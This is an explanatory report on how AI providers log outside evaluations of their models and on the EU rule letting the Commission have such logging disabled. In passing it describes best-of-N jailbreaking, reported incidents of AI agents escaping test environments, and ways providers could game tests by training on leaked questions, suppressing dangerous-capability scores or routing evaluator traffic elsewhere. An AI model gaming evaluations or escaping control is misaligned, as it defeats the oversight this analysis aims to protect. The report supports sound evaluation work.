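# Logging and confidentiality in outside evaluations of AI models

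## What does a provider record when someone else tests its model?

In an outside evaluation, someone other than the developer tests an AI model, usually to find out whether it has dangerous capabilities or whether its safeguards hold. The tester may be a regulator, a public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or an independent organisation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how the largest AI companies now use such tests when they assess risk before a release. But the testers can often only send the model questions and read its answers.

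The model usually stays on the company's own servers during an outside test, and those servers keep records. The records can show the company what the test contains. They also help it catch theft and misuse, and may later be evidence of what happened. In 2026 the EU gave the European Commission the power to have such logging switched off, and the software industry proposed a jointly agreed logging protocol instead.

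The *provider* is the company that develops a model and gives others access to it, and the *evaluator* is whoever tests the model from outside. A *provider-side log* is any record of an evaluation stored on systems the provider controls. Providers keep most of these records for commercial reasons and for every customer, so their documentation for paying customers is a good guide to the defaults, though an evaluator may negotiate other terms.

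### The path of one prompt

Suppose an evaluator writes an unpublished question that asks a model to find the flaw in a piece of server software. A script on the evaluator's computer puts the question into a request, adds a secret key that identifies the evaluator's account, and sends the request over an encrypted connection to the provider's API, which lets other programs use the model.

A request first reaches a gateway, which checks the key and passes the request on. The gateway can keep an *access log*, which records who connected, when, to what and how much, but not the prompts and answers. OpenAI, for example, returns the requesting organisation's name, the processing time and a unique request ID with each response. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* describes entries with the time, the resource and the caller's IP address, some of which Google may redact. AWS's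 *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, which covers Amazon's service for running other companies' models, also lists the type of credentials used to make a call.

Cloud companies write audit logs for the customer, whose administrators decide who on their side may open them. The provider also keeps its own records, which OpenAI calls "system data" (account details, usage statistics, billing information, support requests) and uses to run the service. Staff who send invoices, answer support tickets or look for stolen keys need some of this data.

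An access log does not contain the question about the server software, but it can still reveal a lot about the test. If an account in a regulator's name makes four thousand calls to an unreleased model in one night, anyone reading the log can tell that a test is under way and roughly how large it is. Metadata can also include some of the test's content. OpenAI counts the "structured output schema", the template a customer supplies to get answers in a fixed format, as system data. If an evaluator's template has a field called "exploit_works", the metadata will therefore show part of what is being tested.

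Behind the gateway, a *content log* can record the prompts sent and the answers returned. Google Cloud publishes the layout of one such log, which contains the full request, the full response, the model and its version, the time, a request ID and the delay before the answer. Customers use the log to analyse their own traffic, and they choose the database table that stores it. Amazon's equivalent is off until the customer turns it on, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*.

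The content logs that matter for a secret test are the ones the provider keeps for its own use. By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or protection from harm requires it. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers. Some customers can have their content left out, for instance under zero data retention, a contractual setting in which the provider agrees not to store prompts and responses after serving them. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company by default keeps no conversation content unless a feature needs it, but it requires 30 days of retention for its most capable models, the Mythos class, which evaluators of dangerous capabilities are most likely to be testing.

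Tools that make testing more convenient can lengthen these retention periods. Anthropic stores requests for 29 days when a customer submits them in bulk for later processing, which is an obvious way to run a few thousand test questions. A test set loaded into OpenAI's own evaluation tool stays on OpenAI's servers until someone deletes it.

Companies differ in who may open a content log. OpenAI's enterprise privacy page, as the tracking site ConductAtlas captured it in July 2026, limits access to stored API data to employees who need it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance, and to specialised contractors. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* promises stricter limits for customers who would otherwise have nothing stored. It says that by default no employee can read the retained conversations, but that a small set of approved reviewers can do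 so through a controlled path, for example after an automated system flags something. A separate log, which the reviewers cannot alter, records each access.

Eligible customers can see part of that further log. According to Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, each entry gives the time, the employee's department, a reason code such as "safety_review" and the ID of the message they opened, but never their name. Entries reach the customer within two business days. They cover only human viewing, so a customer's feed can be empty even if automated systems processed every prompt.

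Those automated systems produce the *misuse flags*. A classifier scores the prompt and the answer for signs of prohibited use, and a high score can change how the provider handles the text. For its ordinary models, Google Cloud may start logging a customer's prompts once a classifier detects suspicious activity. It keeps them for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may assess them. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. Anthropic keeps flagged prompts and answers for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

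Providers say they need this because some attacks can't be detected from a single request. Anthropic's example is "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. An evaluation of dangerous capabilities looks much the same to the provider, since it also involves many harmful requests with small changes between them. Unless the provider exempts the account, the evaluator's prompts are therefore more likely to be flagged than an ordinary customer's, and flagged prompts are the ones that staff read and the company keeps longest.

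A flag need not include the text that triggered it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a design in which OpenAI staff see only an alert's category and severity. That would hide the wording of the server question, but a hacking alert from a known evaluator's account would still reveal what the evaluator is testing for.

Finally, the prompt reaches the machines that run the model, which produce *telemetry* and working data. Telemetry consists of measurements such as processing times, token counts (a token is a fragment of a word) and error codes, which engineers use to find faults and plan capacity. The working data is more closely tied to the prompt's content. When several requests begin with the same text, a server can avoid repeating work by caching the intermediate numbers the model computed while reading it. OpenAI may hold these encrypted on the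 machine for up to 24 hours. Anthropic holds its version in memory, along with cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of the text), and deletes both soon after the cache expires. Both companies allow this even for customers with zero data retention. The exposure is minor, but an evaluator ought to ask what "nothing stored" means in technical terms.

When evaluators get more than an interface and may inspect source code, internal documents or the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produced), the provider will want a *file-access log* of who opened what. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails that record who connected to a server, which files they accessed and which operations they performed. These logs are meant to prevent theft and leaks, so the provider's security staff would normally read them. They can also reveal what an evaluator is investigating. If an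 evaluator opens the code of the safety filter and then the list of its known failures, those staff can infer what the next test will probably be about.

### What the evaluator keeps

The *evaluator-side log* is the evaluator's record of its tests, the model's answers and the scoring. Like the provider's content log, it includes the prompts and answers. It also records which capability a question was meant to probe, what counted as a correct answer, and which runs the evaluator threw out and why, none of which the provider normally receives. An evaluator can reveal some of this information by having the provider's own model grade the answers, because the marking scheme then passes through the same gateway as the questions.

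The evaluator cannot see whether a classifier flagged a request or whether anyone at the provider read it. Shared identifiers can partly solve this problem. Anthropic advises customers to save the message ID that comes with every answer so that they can match it against any later notice of human access. An evaluator who does this can identify which test question someone opened.

### Where the model runs

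Researchers usually classify an evaluator's access to a model by depth. With *black-box* access, the evaluator can send prompts and read outputs. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to each word. *White-box* access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) adds a "de facto white-box" level, at which the evaluator can run any process on the model but cannot copy it.

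Depth determines what the evaluator can learn. What the provider can learn depends mostly on whose machines do the computing.

When an evaluator works through an interface, the provider can record everything described so far, and deeper access gives it more to record. The provider can see which layer of the network an evaluator is studying if the evaluator requests that layer's activity. If an evaluator retrains a model through OpenAI's interface, OpenAI keeps the job's data until someone deletes it. Under de facto white-box access, the evaluator's analysis code runs on the provider's hardware, where the provider could in principle read it.

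When evaluators work on the provider's premises, the test runs on the same machines, and the provider can also watch the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues list measures that other industries use for sensitive inspections: review rooms, escorts, personnel screening, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and a ban on wireless connections from outside devices. All of these protect the provider. If the evaluators also have to write their scripts on company computers, the provider can see drafts and abandoned ideas that would never have been sent through an interface. On-site evaluation may be the worst of the three arrangements for keeping the test secret, although Tlaie and Farrell, in a discussion of security, call it "the preferred but currently unfeasible format".

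When an evaluator runs a copy of the weights on its own machines, the provider sees the handover and nothing after it unless the evaluator reports back. Google Cloud similarly always keeps an audit record when a model is exported, but logs prompts to the model only if the customer has asked for that. Handing over the weights also puts the provider's most valuable asset on somebody else's disks. Much of the work on "structured access", meaning controlled interfaces to a model's internals, aims to give evaluators detailed access without handing over the weights.

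When a cloud company hosts the provider's model, the provider may still receive an evaluator's prompts, at least for the strongest models. AWS blocks calls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 until the customer agrees to let AWS retain data and share it with Anthropic, and Google Cloud also requires sharing with Anthropic for both models. Anthropic says the retained data stays in the cloud company's environment. These statements are hard to reconcile, and an evaluator would be prudent to assume that the prompts can reach Anthropic.

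### Three properties that pull apart

*Evaluation integrity* means that a result reflects the model as it is, not knowledge of the test or interference with it. *Evaluation confidentiality* means that test items, methods and aims stay unknown to those who could exploit them. An *audit trail* is a record complete and trustworthy enough for a third party to reconstruct what happened. Confidentiality mainly serves integrity, because a provider that knows the questions can prepare for them. An audit trail also serves integrity, because it can expose interference, but it can conflict with confidentiality.

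Suppose the evaluator sends 200 unpublished questions like the one about the server software, the model solves 130, and the evaluator reports 65%. The provider objects that the evaluator tested an outdated version and cut off long answers. If the provider kept a full content log, an arbitrator could review all 200 exchanges and recompute the score. But that log also stores all 200 questions on the provider's disks. Someone who reads them could have the next model trained on similar problems, and it might then solve 180 without being any better at finding flaws in general. OpenAI promises not to train on API data unless the customer opts in, but an evaluator cannot check that from outside, and the promise does not prevent anyone from learning what the evaluator cares about.

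If the provider kept only an access log, the evaluator's questions would stay secret. The log would show that 200 requests reached a particular model on a particular night, which might settle the complaint about the version, but it would not show what the model answered. The evaluator's own log contains the answers, but the provider can object that the evaluator could have edited it.

Records differ widely in what they reveal and to whom, so switching all logging on or off is a crude choice. It would be better to decide which records to keep, who can read them and when, so that the test is protected and the provider can still see how its model is being used.

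## What does EU law say about logging during an evaluation?

EU law allows, but does not require, the European Commission to make this crude choice when it tests a model itself. The power comes from one sentence in a July 2026 regulation that fills in the details of Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 92 itself does not mention logging, and the software industry disputes that it can support such a power.

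### When the Commission may test a model

Article 92 of the AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission's *Article 92*, an online edition of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, gives two grounds for an evaluation. The Commission may check whether a provider is meeting its obligations, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. It can start such an investigation on its own or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act.

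The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, carries out the evaluation after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, it can choose them from a standing list or the scientific panel, or hire them through procurement. It must consider whether an expert has ties to the provider, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months. Experts must commit to keeping sensitive information confidential.

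Article 92 lets the Commission request access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code. The 2026 regulation lists many things this phrase covers, including the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. The Commission can request more access than the provider's own employees have. Its request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land (2026), a news site on digital marketing.

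Article 92 doesn't allow the Commission to test a model in secret, because the provider learns from the request for access that a test is coming and why. The AI Office may also have already discussed the provider's own testing and safeguards with it, in what the Act calls a "structured dialogue". The Commission can still keep secret the questions, the scoring, and what the evaluators decide to look at next.

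The logging clause also leaves out a lot of outside testing, because it covers only access that the Commission requests under Article 92. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told journalists in November 2026 that the Act requires providers of very capable models to have external experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Experts engaged by the provider itself cannot invoke the clause and have to negotiate about logs like any other customer.

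### The draft and the replies to it

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. Article 2(1) of the draft, as quoted by PPC Land, would let the Commission make providers "disable and remove any logging measures" that might show how it had used a model, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation required. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes the provision in nearly the same words.

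Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supported the clause on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. He called it "welcome and proportionate" because a provider could otherwise watch the Commission's tests and adapt the model's behaviour. In his two sentences on the clause, he gave no example of a provider doing this and did not discuss what record would remain afterwards. His heading, "Prohibition on tracking of Commission evaluations", makes the clause sound stronger than it was, since it would have no effect until the Commission decided to use it.

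CCIA Europe (2026) asked the Commission to delete the power. The association says it represents a broad range of computer, communications and internet companies, but its response doesn't name them. It argued that providers need logs to document access, monitor security and comply with the law. It also argued that turning logging off would conflict with Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act, which it paraphrases as requiring adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. It suggested instead using confidentiality commitments and technical safeguards, such as controlled evaluation environments, that leave logging in place.

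BSA (2026), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, also wanted the clause deleted. Its 46 listed members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere, which develop general-purpose models, and companies better known for other products, such as Docusign and Zoom. Anthropic, Google and Meta are not listed. Because its membership is so mixed, BSA's position may not be that of OpenAI or any other single provider.

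BSA found no basis for the clause in the text of Article 92. It also objected that a provider without logs could no longer verify that evaluators had used its source code, weights or production systems only for the stated purpose. If provider-side logging could compromise an evaluation, BSA wrote, the solution should be a "jointly agreed logging protocol" that protects both the confidentiality of the test and the provider's security. It did not describe what the protocol would contain.

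The Actuarial Association of Europe represents a profession outside the AI industry that uses general-purpose models to price insurance and calculate reserves. Its *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) strongly supported the regulation's aims but noted that inspectors normally treat an audit trail of their access as a key safeguard. Without one, the association warned, the Commission might find it harder to show which steps its evaluators took and to justify measures against a provider. It asked the Commission to consider narrowing or replacing the clause to preserve an audit trail. It did not specify who should keep that trail, so a log kept by the evaluators might satisfy it, whereas CCIA Europe wants the provider's own logging to continue.

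AI & Partners, a business association in the Netherlands, replied on the day the draft appeared. The passages PPC Land quotes from the reply are about employee-level access and the lack of any way to contest the terms of access before complying. They are not about logging, although PPC Land presents the reply as a sign of concern about the logging power. The complaint about contesting terms does apply to logging, because a provider that thinks an order to switch off its logs goes too far would have to comply while it argues, unless a court suspended the order.

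BSA and CCIA Europe argued that less drastic measures could prevent a provider's logs from compromising a test. Neither denied that the logs could do so. The main question, which is mostly technical, is therefore whether a provider can keep a record that is useful for its security without learning what the test contains.

### What the Commission adopted

The European Commission adopted the regulation on 20 July 2026. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The logging power now has its own paragraph, Article 2(3). The Commission may require a provider to "disable" logging that could track the Commission's access, but only as far as integrity and confidentiality require. The draft had the same limit, but the final text drops the draft's words "and remove".

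On other points, the final text is closer to what the associations wanted. BSA had complained that the draft did not tie the scope of access to the purpose of the evaluation, and Article 2(2) now requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. CCIA Europe had objected that providers could not suggest secure ways of sharing real-time data, and Article 14(4) now allows the Commission to invite such suggestions. The regulation does not provide for similar suggestions on logging, nor does it mention an agreed protocol. It does not prevent the Commission from agreeing one with a provider, however, and the structured dialogue would be an obvious time to do so.

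What the loss of "and remove" changes is a matter of interpretation, because the regulation contains no explanation of it. There are at least three possible readings:

- *Removing a logging measure could mean uninstalling it.* A provider's logging is often part of the gateway that handles every customer's requests, so taking it out could be a substantial engineering job and might leave a gap after the test. If the provider only has to disable the measure, it can switch it back on when the evaluators leave.
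- *"Remove" could also have covered records that already exist.* The Commission might then have ordered a provider to delete what it had logged before the order arrived. This reading was always a stretch, since the draft's wording referred to logging "measures" and not to logs.
- *The change may have no practical effect.* The Commission may have considered the word redundant. It can still set "conditions" for access under Article 2(1), and it might try to make deletion one of them.

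The reading about uninstalling fits the words best, but an evaluator should plan for the possibility that the Commission can't order deletion. If the Commission has sent 40 of its 200 unpublished questions about server software when it discovers that the provider is storing them, it can have logging switched off for the other 160. Without the power to order deletion, it would need another legal basis to get the first 40 deleted, or would have to rely on the provider to delete them voluntarily. The Commission should therefore settle what the provider may log before it sends the first prompt.

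### What the final wording leaves open

Under Article 2(3), the Commission may order a provider to change its logging but doesn't have to, so normal logging continues until the Commission gives that order. It could put the order in its decision requesting access, since that decision must specify the conditions of access. But Article 2(3) doesn't require this, and it has no rule on when logging may resume.

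It is also hard to tell why the Commission included the clause. EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the reasons for the rules and that courts use to interpret them. None of this regulation's six recitals mentions logging, though the first explains that specifying the means of access serves legal certainty and proportionality. Uuk's explanation, that providers might adapt the model, is plausible, but it comes from the Future of Life Institute, not the Commission.

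The clause's largest gap is that it does not distinguish content logs from access logs. It covers "any" logging measure that "could" track or record the Commission's access. Read literally, this includes both kinds of log, the misuse classifier's flags, and perhaps the hashes in a prompt cache. A narrower reading would take "access" to mean only the act of connecting, but then the clause would not cover content logs, which are the most revealing records. The Commission more likely intended the broad reading.

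The words "to the extent necessary" are then the only basis for treating one kind of log differently from another. If the Commission applies them to each kind separately, the results can differ considerably. The case for disabling the content log is strong when the questions are unpublished, but weak when the Commission is rerunning a public test to check a score the provider has reported. The case is usually weaker for an ordinary access log, because the Commission has already told the provider about the evaluation. A log of which files the evaluators open is an exception, since it can show what they suspect.

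The decision requesting access may set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how fast the model must answer) and throughput (how many requests it must handle). If the provider has to switch off all telemetry, it cannot easily show that it met them. This suggests that the Commission would be wise to let the provider keep some technical records, or at least that reading "any logging measures" literally would make other parts of the regulation harder to apply.

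Systems that detect misuse can block prompts as well as record them. Article 2(2) requires the provider to ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. The Commission could rely on that paragraph to have its account exempted from blocking, and on Article 2(3) to stop the system from storing its flags. It would probably need both to test for dangerous capabilities.

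Article 2(3) mentions only "the Commission's access", but it probably also covers access by outside experts, who may do the testing. Experts act on the Commission's behalf, and Article 92 gives them no right of access of their own, so any access they have is the Commission's. A provider could argue that the clause does not cover them, since the regulation names experts expressly where it gives them duties. Even if the clause does cover them, providers still have more reason to want a record of the experts' work than of the Commission's own. CCIA Europe worried, for example, that one expert might evaluate several competing companies and leak trade secrets between them.

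The Commission can order "the provider" to disable logging, but this leaves another gap because many models run on cloud platforms that belong to other companies. BSA raised this problem about access to infrastructure, noting that a model's provider may have no legal or contractual authority over the systems that host it. The same problem applies to logs. If the Commission tests a model through a cloud company's service, that company's gateway may keep its own record of each call, and an order to the model's provider does not obviously bind the cloud company.

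The regulation also contains no procedure for checking that logging is off, and an outsider can't tell whether it is. The Commission could inspect the settings through its access to the hosting infrastructure, which would take time and expertise, or it could trust the provider's assurance. Trusting the assurance would put it in much the same position as a customer with zero data retention.

No provision requires the Commission or its experts to keep their own log when the provider's log is off, so the actuaries' concern remains unresolved. Any competent evaluator would record its prompts and results, but the regulation neither specifies what that record must contain nor protects it from later changes.

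### Does Article 92 support the clause?

BSA is right that Article 92 does not mention logging, but its submission does not discuss Article 92(6), the provision the Commission relied on. Article 92(6) requires the Commission to adopt implementing acts, which are secondary rules that supply the details a law needs to work in practice. These acts must set out "the detailed arrangements and the conditions for the evaluations". Whether the provider may watch the test looks like a condition for the evaluation in the ordinary sense of the words.

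A stronger version of the objection draws on comments that CCIA Europe and BSA made about other parts of the draft. CCIA Europe objected to the power to order interim measures because an implementing regulation cannot go beyond the powers in the law it implements. BSA objected to the power to modify a system's state, calling Article 92 "an evaluation power, not an intervention power". Together, these points make a serious argument about logging. Article 92 obliges the provider to open its model to the Commission, but it does not clearly oblige the provider to change its own security systems, and one might expect the legislature to decide on such an intrusion itself.

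The strength of this argument depends on what the Commission orders. An order not to store the prompts from one account for three weeks looks like a practical arrangement for a test, but an order that gives experts access to the weights and tells the provider to stop all monitoring of the machines that hold them looks much more like a new power. A court could uphold the clause by reading it narrowly, so the limit to what is necessary matters for the clause's legality as well as its scope.

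The Commission adopted the regulation in accordance with the opinion of the Artificial Intelligence Committee, through which the member states supervise such acts. That makes the clause politically safer, but the committee cannot enlarge the Commission's powers, and only the EU courts can decide whether the clause exceeds them. A provider that receives an access decision can ask the courts to annul it and argue that the clause behind it is invalid. The regulation suspends the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine while the Commission's decision is before the Court of Justice.

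It is also uncertain whether the Commission could fine a provider that grants access but leaves its logs on. Article 92 refers to fines for "failure to provide access", and the provider could argue that it did provide access. If the access decision makes disabling logging a condition, the Commission can reply that access with logging is not the access it requested. Without that condition, its case for a fine would be considerably weaker. This is another reason to include the order to disable logging in the decision and to explain it there.

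### Does it conflict with the cybersecurity duty?

CCIA Europe's argument relies on Article 55(1)(d), which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, while the Commission can check the compliance of any general-purpose model. The argument therefore doesn't cover other general-purpose models, although their providers may still have good security reasons for keeping logs.

Providers of the most capable models must ensure "adequate" cybersecurity. In CCIA Europe's paraphrase, this duty requires a level of protection but does not prescribe a particular tool. A conflict arises only if a provider cannot protect the model adequately without logging the Commission's sessions. Providers' practice suggests that they can often do without content logs. OpenAI and Anthropic both serve some customers without storing their prompts, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought security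 required keeping every prompt.

But Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models, which the Commission has most reason to test, points the other way. Access logs are also harder to give up than content logs. If several people can reach the weights and nobody records who connected, the provider may not be able to tell a legitimate session from one run by a thief with a stolen account. CCIA Europe's argument is therefore weak against an order that covers only prompts and answers, but fairly strong against one that covers every record of access to the weights or the infrastructure.

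If the two rules conflicted, the AI Act would prevail, because an implementing regulation ranks below the law it implements. A court would probably try to avoid a conflict by reading Article 2(3) so that it never requires a provider to fall below adequate security. The provider's risk of punishment seems small either way, because the Commission enforces both rules and would struggle to fine a company for a security gap that the Commission itself had ordered.

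Other authorities are a greater worry for providers. CCIA Europe warned that disabling logs could breach duties enforced by data protection authorities, cybersecurity agencies or financial regulators, and the Commission's order wouldn't automatically excuse the breach. The association cited no specific provision, so it's hard to say how often this would happen. A provider that receives an order could reduce the risk by telling the Commission which records other laws require it to keep and asking it to exempt them.

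The law puts some of the responsibility for security on the Commission's side. Article 78(2) of the AI Act requires authorities to have effective cybersecurity measures and to request only strictly necessary data. CCIA Europe complained that the draft regulation had disregarded this provision, and the final regulation applies it to appointed experts as well. Experts must also maintain suitable security protocols throughout their appointment. These duties protect the provider's secrets, but they give the provider no way to check that the experts comply.

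The provider has to trust the experts' promise to keep its secrets, while the Commission can have the logs switched off and doesn't have to rely on a similar promise from the provider. One argument for this difference is that the provider is being examined and would benefit from knowing the questions. But an expert with access to weights or source code could also do serious damage, and a promise is harder to enforce without a record of what the expert did.

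### Since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and began with requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety and security, including independent external evaluations, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Insufficient answers can lead to an evaluation under Article 92, so these requests may be the first step towards a case in which logging matters.

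By early December the Commission did not appear to have announced a decision requesting access to a model, but it was preparing for such tests. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relying on a report by the German technology site heise, wrote in September that the Commission was building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. If the model itself runs in such an environment, the provider's servers have nothing to log and the clause becomes largely unnecessary. If the environment only sends prompts to the provider's API, the provider can still log them. The Commission gave no details that would show which setup it has in mind.

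Recent events have made the clause more awkward to use. On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments and reached other companies' services. According to ECO, Virkkunen complained that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, partly because the companies don't always know what their agents are doing. She said investigations were possible. An evaluation of dangerous capabilities under Article 92 could involve the same kind of agents. If one escaped after the provider had disabled logging at the Commission's request, the provider would know even less than it did in these cases.

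The AI Office has also started to look at "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to an online workshop on the subject in January 2027. Its list of questions includes whether evaluators should see the provider's internal deployment logs, monitoring systems and incident records, and on what grounds a provider may redact or delay their reports. The list does not include whether the provider may log what the evaluators do, but the call describes it as non-exhaustive and allows proposals to go beyond it.

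## How could a provider's logs spoil an evaluation?

A provider's logs can spoil an evaluation only if someone acts on what they contain. Engineers could train the model on the logged questions, or fix its answers to them one at a time. The provider could recognise the evaluator's traffic and serve it a different model or apply stricter safeguards. It could work out what a regulator suspects and prepare a defence. Dangerous test material could also leak from the logs to people who should never see it.

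A provider needs a content log to train on an evaluation's questions, and dangerous material can leak only from a content log, because both risks depend on the actual wording. An access log is enough for a provider to recognise an evaluator, and it also reveals part of what a regulator suspects. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, discuss most of these risks and argue that researchers have focused on protecting providers' secrets and neglected evaluators' secrets.

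### Leaked questions

Suppose a content log has stored the evaluator's 200 unpublished questions about server software. The log doesn't include the marking scheme, but the provider's engineers can work out the correct answers. They can add the solved questions, or a few thousand similar ones they write, to the next version's training data. If the evaluator was testing safeguards, they can add a filter that blocks the 200 attacks it tried but not new ones.

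A provider's logs can spoil an evaluation without anyone acting in bad faith. An automated pipeline that collects training text from logs might treat an evaluator's account like any other, and an engineer who patches a weakness found in the logs may think of the fix as ordinary maintenance.

Training on logged questions can spoil the results when the evaluator reuses those questions on a later version of the model, which it will want to do to compare versions. The first run of a new question isn't affected, because the model answers before the provider can train on it. Filters are a more immediate problem, because a provider can change one in hours, while a serious evaluation that can last for weeks is still running.

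Suppose the model can solve 40% of questions of this kind, so it passes 80 of the 200. Then 50 of the questions (25%) leak. If the provider makes the model pass all 50 and otherwise leaves it unchanged, its expected score rises to 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 = 55%. If the test measures a dangerous ability, the provider would prefer a low score, and making the model fail the leaked questions would lower it to 0.75 × 0.40 = 30%.

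The evaluator can check for this by giving the same version of the model 200 fresh questions of the same difficulty, on which it should still score about 40%. The standard error measures how much the two scores would typically differ by chance. For 55% and 40% on 200 questions each, it is √(0.55 × 0.45/200 + 0.40 × 0.60/200), or about 4.9 points. The 15-point gap is about three standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly once in 400 tries.

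| What the provider does with the 50 leaked questions | Leaked questions passed | Other 150 passed | Score on the old set | Gap to 200 fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 60 | 40% | None |
| Makes the model pass them | 50 | 60 | 55% | 15 points, about 3.0 standard errors |
| Makes the model fail them | 0 | 60 | 30% | 10 points, about 2.1 standard errors |

Suppressed answers are harder to detect than inflated ones. This is a problem for tests of dangerous abilities, which regulators care about most. For the 10-point gap to equal three standard errors, the evaluator would need about 400 questions in each set. With only 200 old questions, the evaluator would need nearly 4,000 fresh ones, because the old score would still be uncertain.

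The comparison also assumes that the two sets are equally hard. The simplest way to ensure this is to write all the questions at the start, draw the first set at random, and keep the rest off the provider's servers. Sending a fresh question through a logged API exposes it like the others, so it can serve as a fresh question only once.

### What test data is worth

New questions expose a provider that has corrected its model's answers to particular test questions, but they may not expose one that has trained its model on the general style of the test. The best evidence for this comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors ask a question and vote on the answers of two anonymous models. Providers that serve their own models receive these questions as API calls.

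In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a mid-sized model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. They compared each copy with one of Meta's Llama models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons, the copy with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test unrelated to the Arena, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

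The researchers treated ArenaHard as held-out material, so the gain did not come simply from memorising its questions. The score would probably have been just as inflated on fresh questions from the same site, while the MMLU score did not improve. An evaluator should therefore write some of its fresh questions in a different format, such as asking the model to find flaws in a working program instead of a short extract.

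The experiment was small, with one run for each mixture and no tuning, and Singh and colleagues think the gain is a lower bound. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They think other providers probably use their own Arena data this way, but they do not show that any provider has done so.

Cohere analysed its own records of 197,217 conversations that the Arena had sent it between November 2024 and April 2025, and found that 7.3% of the questions from December came back word for word in January. It did this openly, to criticise the leaderboard, and the questions came from the public. Still, it is a documented case of a provider keeping the questions from an outside test and learning from them some of what the next month's test would contain.

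A provider may have test material by agreement, as OpenAI does with FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned the 300 core problems, owns them, and has the questions and solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the set, had not made this clear when OpenAI's involvement became public. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted the organisation should have pushed harder for transparency.

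OpenAI's only known commitment not to train on the FrontierMath problems was a "verbal agreement", according to a statement from Epoch AI in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch AI also said there that OpenAI employees had publicly described the problems as strongly held out. None of this shows that OpenAI trained on them, but readers of a FrontierMath score had to rely on an unwritten promise that outsiders could do little to verify. After a major revision in June 2026, Epoch AI still reported that OpenAI had exclusive access to part of the set.

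The 50 holdout problems offer limited protection, because OpenAI receives the questions and only the solutions stay secret. A content log would also give a provider the questions without the solutions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. If each took five hours, a company could have all 50 solved with about 250 hours of work. The holdout is also small. If a model scored 55% on the other 250 problems and 40% on these, the gap would be only about two standard errors.

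### Recognised traffic

A provider can recognise an evaluator by the key sent with each request, without reading any questions. The gateway that checks the key could also send that account's requests to a particular version of the model without storing anything. An order to disable logging under Article 2(3) of the EU regulation therefore would not prevent this, although doing it would break other rules on access.

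Stored records matter more when an evaluator returns under another name, because the provider could use them to link the new account to the old one. It could match the network address, working hours or timing of requests in an access log, or the wording of the questions in a content log. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest provider could compare incoming prompts with known test questions, send the matches to the genuine model, and send all other prompts to a cheaper one.

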